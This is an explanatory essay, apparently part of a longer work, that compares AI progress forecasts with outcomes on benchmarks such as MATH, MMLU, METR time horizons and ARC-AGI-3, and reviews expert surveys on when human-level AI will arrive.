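Self-driving forecasts often turned on what counted as a driverless car. A forecast of a test score looks safer, because anyone can compare it with the result. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best scores that AI systems would have reached on four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the tests were for language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text:

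- **MATH** consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce its own answer, without a calculator.
- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

The best scores at the time were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group, which created MATH, that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

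The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people using a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting the probabilities they believe. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions for June 2022 with the results.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |
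| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, and the results on both language tests fell far into the upper tail. The MATH record came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the official record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

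The forecasters' error looks much the same on either day when measured in years. They had predicted a little over 50% on MATH for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but Minerva reached that level three years early.

The errors were partly due to Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that without this limit there was perhaps a 40% chance his MMLU range would have included the result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026 using software with no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be above 50.3% by then.

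A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new tests. The best score on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The commenter also expected mathematics scores to jump, because a model can solve many more problems once it can reliably do arithmetic and simple algebra. Both were reasons for a wider range of forecasts, though the commenter admitted to thinking of them only afterwards.

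### After the first surprise

Hypermind's forecasters raised their predictions for June 2023, but their median for MMLU in the summer of 2022, 72.5%, was still too low. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would give about 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, again far outside Hypermind's range. The record on MATH rose to 69.6%, which this time was within the forecasters' range.

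In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). He had been slightly too optimistic about MATH, where the result fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly too cautious about MMLU, where it fell at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Most of the improvements he had listed in his written reasoning did happen, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

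He had earlier guessed that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. A year later he had a higher opinion of experts, and offered two explanations. The earlier opinions came from hallway conversations, whereas the later ones were numerical forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. Experts who volunteer a forecast may also be the ones most likely to be right. If so, their good results would be weak evidence of how well researchers in general forecast, including those who answered the AI Impacts surveys.

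Barnett (2021) opened a Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, that came due in January 2025. The record had reached 94.8% by then, and the final crowd forecast was 95%. This close match is less impressive than it looks because forecasters could look up the current record by the last day.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields about several of the same tests. From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' views on long-run threats closer together.

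News of a result could still change the superforecasters' predictions quickly. At first, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva had reached 50.3% just as they were submitting their answers, and many apparently hadn't heard.

XPT participants forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

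These low probabilities mostly reflected expectations about timing, since participants were choosing a year and could put most of their probability on later ones. The experts gave the outcome 8.6%, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Their Brier scores were still close, at about 0.84 and 0.95, because both count as confident forecasts that failed. The gap was similar on three other language-model tests, as the table shows.

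| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models led to all four outcomes, so the outcomes are not independent evidence. Someone who underestimated those advances would get all four wrong.

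By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Across all 38, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the experts' lead on AI didn't extend to the other subjects. On green technology both groups had been too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Different experts forecast AI and green technology, but in both fields they predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen, so the AI experts' success may owe as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge of it.

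The typical individual in either group also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

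As with Go, a stricter version of the Olympiad task was immediately available. The systems that won gold in 2025 had all failed on the sixth problem, usually the hardest, and *Hurtling through 2026* had listed solving the hardest problem in 2026 as one of several markers of the year's progress. In July 2026 multiple systems scored 42 out of 42, so the Olympiad could no longer show which of them was better.

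### From passing a test to scoring on it

In 2021, people could still doubt whether a model would ever do well on MATH. A few years later, most forecasters assumed that scores on new tests would rise, and organisers asked how high they would be by a given date. AI Digest ran such a survey at the end of 2024. Its 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than most researchers did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

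| Test | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

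These forecasts were much better than Hypermind's had been in 2021. One reason is that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%, so people who answered after that had much less to predict. But o3 can't explain the good forecast for RE-Bench, where the record hardly moved.

The forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate. Some participants based theirs on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that wins security contests might also be good at attacking computers. Their forecasts therefore depended on what they expected companies to publish as well as what they expected models to achieve.

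The same people forecast AI revenue less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Although the survey had given them an outdated starting figure, Epoch AI calculates that the growth rates they mentioned would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct one.

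A percentage score becomes less useful to forecast as it approaches 100%. The best model's error rate on MATH fell from 50% in June 2022 to 30% in June 2023 and about 5% by January 2025. After that, the top score could rise by only about five percentage points, however much better the models became.

### Forecasting the length of a task

The research group METR measures models on a scale with no maximum. It records how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon. It is based on how long people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

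METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula behind these figures. METR assumes that a model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

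The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1, and about a seventh if *β* is 0.7. Horizons have recently been doubling every few months, so someone who compares a forecast of one horizon with a measurement of the other could misjudge the date by most of a year.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, about the 80% horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This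 was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. The panel's medians imply that many respondents either relied on the longer record or expected a slowdown.

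The panel also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These dates are hard to reconcile with the forecasts for December. A panellist who expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030 would be predicting that the horizon would take about three years to double. The two medians may come from different people, but the discrepancy also resembles the HLMI results, in which people gave different forecasts depending on whether they had to name a date.

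In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May would pass eight hours in about October 2026. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. These dates are extrapolations, but they show how much growth would have to slow for the experts' median forecast of 2030 to be right.

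By then, METR's highest 50% horizon for a public model had reached 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks. This doesn't settle the panel's forecasts, which were for 80% success. If *β* were between 0.7 and 1, the matching 80% horizon would be about four to seven hours, above all three median forecasts for December.

### How firm the horizon figures are

In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. She gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

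The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. She may have abandoned that median too soon, or the harder tasks may produce lower figures than the old ones would have. METR had few long tasks when it measured Opus 4.6, and the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The scale has no theoretical maximum, but METR can't measure beyond its longest tasks.

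Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Although the models had not changed, the doubling time since 2024 fell as a result from 109 days to 89.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's existing tasks to test how much its results depend on the human times. Those times are uncertain because often only a few people tried a task, and some of them failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and an error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts the date of any given horizon by more than four months. Forecasters can therefore be more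 confident about the pace of progress than about when a model will reach a particular horizon.

Even steady growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for models than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend a trend that includes this easier range may overestimate future progress.

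Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that the line is weak evidence about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs because they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check.

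If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, AI performance on real work would be only about five doublings behind the benchmark, or eighteen months at the recent pace. Naam thinks the ratio is growing. If so, a forecaster could predict METR's numbers correctly for years and still be badly wrong about when AI will do research on its own.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the conditions of the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to work out both by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, a model had scored 70.3% or 100%, depending on the software around it.

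This software, called a harness, shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two changes had tripled the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed a long history to fit in the model's memory. Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

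ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation's standard harness lets the model carry some notes forward. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize had tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that the later result for GPT-6.2 Astra had the same condition.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
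|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | Under 1% | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI has a reasonable case. People who play the games remember what they have tried, and customers can use its models with both settings on. A test that takes away a model's memory may mostly measure how well the model performs without it. But a standard harness lets people compare models under the same conditions, and a company that adapts the harness could build in some of the skill the test is supposed to measure. How much of that happened here depends on whether the same software also helps on games it wasn't designed around.

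The choice of harness makes a large difference to a forecast of when a model would first score 95% on ARC-AGI-3. If any harness is allowed, the answer is September 2026, six months after the benchmark's launch. If only the standard harness counts, GPT-6.2 Astra was still 25 points short in November.

MATH had a milder version of this problem. The record without a calculator was 69.6% in June 2023. In August, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running its own programs. The rules for the forecasting questions were meant for models without a calculator, because a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. But at least one reader found nothing in the text of the Metaculus question that ruled out a calculator.

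### A long-unsolved problem

Grace and colleagues added new tasks to their 2023 survey, including solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem "without more input from humans". The surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave this an even chance of being feasible within 27 years, or by about 2050.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and it was correct. The problem could not be dismissed as too new or too easy, but Alpöge had guided the approach for much of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the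 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Whether this meets the 2023 wording depends on the word "more". The respondents must have allowed an AI to use what people had already written about mathematics, since language models learn from it. The most natural reading is that someone may state the problem but not suggest how to attack it. Alpöge's guidance seems to break that rule. A looser reading would allow early advice as long as the AI did the decisive work alone, and judging by his remark, it may have done so.

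The survey asked only whether the task was feasible, and Alpöge's help doesn't prove that Claude needed it. Anthropic could test whether the help was necessary by giving the problem without hints to a model trained before the proof came out, though a failure might only mean that the model hadn't run for long enough.

By July 2026, OpenAI was crediting GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a less famous problem, the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s. It states that in any network with no single link whose removal would disconnect part of it, some collection of loops covers every link exactly twice. If Sol needed nothing beyond the statement of the problem, the milestone was reached before Alpöge's announcement.

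On either account, AI reached or came close to this milestone about 24 years before the forecast date. The forecast could still have been reasonable, because if the waiting time were exponential with a median of 27 years, the chance of success within three years would be 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%.

Respondents may also have thought about one typical problem, although the task required solving only one of many. If twenty famous problems each had an independent 2% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of at least one being solved that year would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The expected wait for the first solution would be about three years, compared with fifty years for any particular problem.

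For the same reason, the Riemann proof doesn't show when the remaining Millennium Prize problems will be solved. Yam News reported in late November 2026 that several of the seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize from an American institute, were still open. They included P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find every answer it can quickly check. A forecast about one of these problems would need to name it and specify how much advice a mathematician may give.

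### When AI will match the forecasters

In early 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated when an AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of predicting future events. The median estimate was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but it relied on the written reasons in the institute's own report. Several superforecasters had predicted an early date because they thought the test favoured AI:

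- The human score came from a single round in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, which adds uncertainty.
- Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to numbers helps more than judgement.
- ForecastBench tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them could beat the human score by luck.

The last objection can matter a lot. If there were a 5% chance in each round that some system would get ahead by luck, and the 26 rounds in a year were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in the year would be 1 − 0.95^26, or 74%. A resolution criterion could prevent this by requiring the same system to stay ahead over several rounds.

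One superforecaster, though, thought the last step would be "brutally hard", because an AI would also have to know when not to be confident. At the time, superforecasters still led the overall ranking. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment thought people would keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because "machines are backward looking by definition". He gave no date or score, so it would be hard to tell when a machine's performance had disproved his claim.

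Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions, which avoids the problem of the 2024 baseline. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won it before. An AI system can still win a single contest by luck, particularly when many systems enter.

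Luck matters less in a comparison between teams. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best automated forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

Better models may account for only about half of that change. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the underlying models improved by about 0.9 points a month, or roughly 11 points a year. The best bots also had software that searched for news and combined several answers, which added another 5 to 11 points in autumn 2025. Together these would total 16 to 22 points, if scores from the different Metaculus contests are comparable. Someone who considered only the improvement in the models would have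 expected the gap to take nearly two years to close.

By the summer of 2026, a team of bots was forecasting about as well as a team of professionals on Metaculus. That was two years before even the superforecasters' median date for LEAP's question, but the tie doesn't resolve that question, which was about a particular score on ForecastBench.

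## Answers of "never" and dates for human-level AI, 2006 to 2026

ForecastBench scores let people check whether an AI has passed the superforecasters. Human-level AI has no agreed test, and most forecasts of it are not yet due. But pollsters have asked about it for decades, so we can compare how many people ruled it out at different times and what dates the others gave.

### How many people said "never"

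In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field. The organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said "never" and another 50 said "more than 50 years".

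The audience included many prominent researchers. But according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser, who studies AI forecasts, warned that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about whether machines could be conscious.

Two other votes that day suggest that the wording mattered a great deal. In one, 21% said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. In the other, 14% said the same about the brain's architecture. The share of "never" answers in the same room therefore ranged from 14% to 41% on questions that sound much alike.

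Doubt had probably grown since the 1970s. Müller and Bostrom also give the results of a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie, who bet against Levy, published in 1973. The figures for "intelligence at adult human level" are 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom call these percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, well over half of the answers were for fifty years or less, compared with 19% at AI@50.

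Three later expert polls let respondents answer "never". Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), as described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Walsh (2017) surveyed researchers in AI and robotics for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The table also includes AI@50 and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

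| Poll | Who replied | What machines had to do | Possible answers | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference participants | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | Four ranges of years, or "never" | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | A year up to 5000, or "never", for each of three probabilities | 1.2% for a 10% chance, 4.1% for 50%, 16.5% for 90% |
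| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | Be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | Three ranges of years, or "never" | 25% |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301 AI and robotics experts | The same as for Müller and Bostrom | Six years up to 2100, "after 2100" or "never", for each of three probabilities | Not reported |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 875 researchers asked for dates | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | A number of years for each of three probabilities | Probably about four people, for 90% |

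No two percentages in the last column measure the same thing, so they don't show a fall from 41% in 2006 to almost nothing in 2023. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, a much harder milestone than doing most jobs, so more people were likely to rule it out. The 2023 form had no box for "never", so anyone who wanted to give that answer had to type it in a field meant for a number.

Müller and Bostrom's three figures differ because someone who thinks the eventual chance of human-level AI is 80% should tick "never" only for the 90% question. The three figures together therefore show roughly how strong people's doubts were. Only seven of the 170 respondents thought human-level AI would probably never be achieved, while 28 put its eventual chance below 90%.

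Walsh notes that Etzioni's results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's if Etzioni's question is compared with their question about a 90% chance, though he warns against concluding much from this. Their 50% question seems a better match. Someone who can give only one answer will probably give the one they find most likely, so a fellow who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving eventually is unlikely to have said "never". On the 50% question, 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said "never", compared with 25% of Etzioni's. Either the harder milestone in Etzioni's survey or the choice of people could explain the difference.

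Forecasts depend on who is polled. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 2011 poll of 60 people at an AGI conference, almost 90% of whom expected AGI before 2100. The largest of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, with 72 people, came from similar conferences. Only 29 people came from the hundred most-cited AI authors.

Etzioni presented his results as a refutation of Bostrom, who had used the earlier poll in his book *Superintelligence*. Two thirds of the fellows had chosen "in more than 25 years", which covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, was among the fellows who chose that option. He and Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and expected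 superintelligence later, so most of them could have chosen the same option as Russell.

### How the analysis can hide doubt

Surveyors have handled answers of "never" in three ways. Müller and Bostrom left them out of their averages. This hardly affects their 50% date, but the 90% date of 2075 omits 28 people who answered "never". If their answers were counted as later than any year given, the median would move to about the 60th percentile of the years given.

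For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the highest number of years anyone else had entered, instead of the 100 million years they used for 2023. They report that the exact number did not affect the results.

Fitting a gamma curve hides doubt even when people have expressed it. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 40% chance that machines will ever do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked how likely this is within ten, twenty and forty years, they answer 1%, 10% and 30%, the median answers in 2016 according to AI Impacts. A gamma curve can pass close to all three points, but it keeps rising, to 50% after about sixty years and 90% after about 130. The group average then counts this person as thinking human-level AI is more likely than not by the 2070s.

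The problem is worse for full automation of labour, the surveys' term for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median answers were a 0% chance within ten years, 0.01% within twenty and 3% within fifty. A gamma curve that reaches 50% after about 115 years fits those answers almost as well as one that reaches it after about 160. For people who gave such answers, the 50% date depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

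### The dates from 2016 to 2023

The surveys by Grace and colleagues are the best record of how the dates changed, because each used the same definitions and averaging method.

| Milestone and probability | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

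The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. The 50% date for full automation moved 26 years later over the first period and 48 years earlier over the second. But its 10% date was still a year later in 2023 than in 2016, so only part of the probability curve had moved earlier.

A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. But in the 2023 survey, researchers put full automation 69 years after HLMI, a gap more than five times as large as the shift in HLMI dates since the previous survey. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the two dates.

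Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, then name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science and then health care. Someone who has just pictured a machine failing at surgery or research may well give a later date than someone asked only about "every task".

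If that is the reason, neither date is very reliable as a forecast, but the change between surveys is still meaningful, as it was with the two framings.

### What AlphaGo and ChatGPT changed

Nobody asked these researchers about HLMI both just before and just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the match's effect on their forecasts is hard to measure. The 2016 survey began two months after the match. Among respondents who were asked for dates, as in Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 2057, compared with 2040 in that poll. Some of the difference comes from a stricter definition, since the 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

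Walsh's survey, conducted in early 2017, avoids that problem because it used Müller and Bostrom's definition. AI researchers gave a 50% date of 2061 and roboticists gave 2065, compared with 2050 from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The samples differ, and Walsh's respondents had to choose from a short list of years, but these figures give little support to the idea that AlphaGo led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner.

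Walsh's medians for the 90% date were 2109 and 2118. The last year on his list was 2100, so the exact medians depend on how he treated answers of "after 2100". But medians later than 2100 mean that more than half of the experts expected the chance of human-level AI to stay below 90% for the rest of the century.

The only repeat survey of the same people points in the same direction. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them with their earlier answers about HLMI. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in 2019, so their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

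The change was not statistically significant, and with 49 people it could easily be chance. But the same people answered both times, so the change can't be due to a difference in who replied, as changes between the other surveys might be. The panel's result is therefore some evidence against a large shift towards earlier dates between 2016 and 2019. It can't show whether AlphaGo had already moved the panel members' forecasts earlier before they first answered.

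In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also asked a new group about a milestone that sounds easier: doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The group's 50% date was 2060. In the 2016 answers, analysed the same way, the 50% date for the harder milestone was 2058.

The evidence of an effect is much stronger for ChatGPT. Excluding extreme answers, the average predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI among people asked for dates was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). The publication venues added in 2023 again made little difference.

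The survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events in those fourteen months. Grace and colleagues mention two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI, and governments beginning to discuss regulation. Researchers may have changed their dates partly because of what they saw the models do and partly because their colleagues had started talking about human-level AI as a near prospect.

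It seems reasonable that a chatbot would affect these forecasts more than a Go program would. The question is about doing every human task, and ChatGPT could attempt many of them, though often badly, while AlphaGo could only play Go.

### Forecasts from outside the field

Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written largely by academics, through an article about a program that had beaten top poker players. Their 50% date was 2039, more than two decades before the experts', and their 90% date was 2060. People who follow a survey link in an article about an AI victory may be unusually impressed by AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public expects.

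Metaculus has repeatedly asked its users when the first general AI system will arrive. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The users are volunteers who like forecasting, but their forecasts moved earlier, as the researchers' did.

Members of the public on the LEAP panel have changed their ratings much less than experts and superforecasters. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate how much AI would have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Because both surveys asked about 2040, a higher rating could mean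 that someone expected AI to arrive sooner or to matter more once it did.

### Asking whether and when separately

In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP's panellists also answered a question about AGI that kept the two kinds of doubt apart. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, supposing that it happened. AGI meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

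- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of human-level AI before 2100. If it did arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, and their median date was 2047.

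Multiplying the two parts, *p* × *F(t)*, gives the overall chance. For the experts, this is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. Giving 2050 as the experts' even-odds date would be about seven years too early, because it leaves out the chance that human-level AI never arrives.

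Besides "never", the remaining 20% includes the possibility that AGI arrives later, for example in 2110, or that a war or a ban stops the work. The panellists might also disagree about whether a system qualifies, as Brooks did about his taxi.

These answers can be compared with those from the 2022 tournament described earlier, in which forecasters predicted when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

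| Group | By 2050, asked in 2022 | By 2050, asked in 2026 | By 2100, asked in 2022 | By 2100, asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | A little over 40% | 74.8% | 80% |
| Experts | 45.5% | About 40% | 85% | 80% |

The superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, while their probability of AGI by 2100 rose by only about five points. Most of them already thought in 2022 that AGI would come this century, so the main change was that they expected it sooner. The experts' probabilities for both dates barely changed. The comparison is rough, because the polls asked different people and used different criteria, one man's opinion in one and a panel majority in the other. It is still the clearest sign in any of these polls that expected dates have changed more than doubts about whether AGI will come at all.

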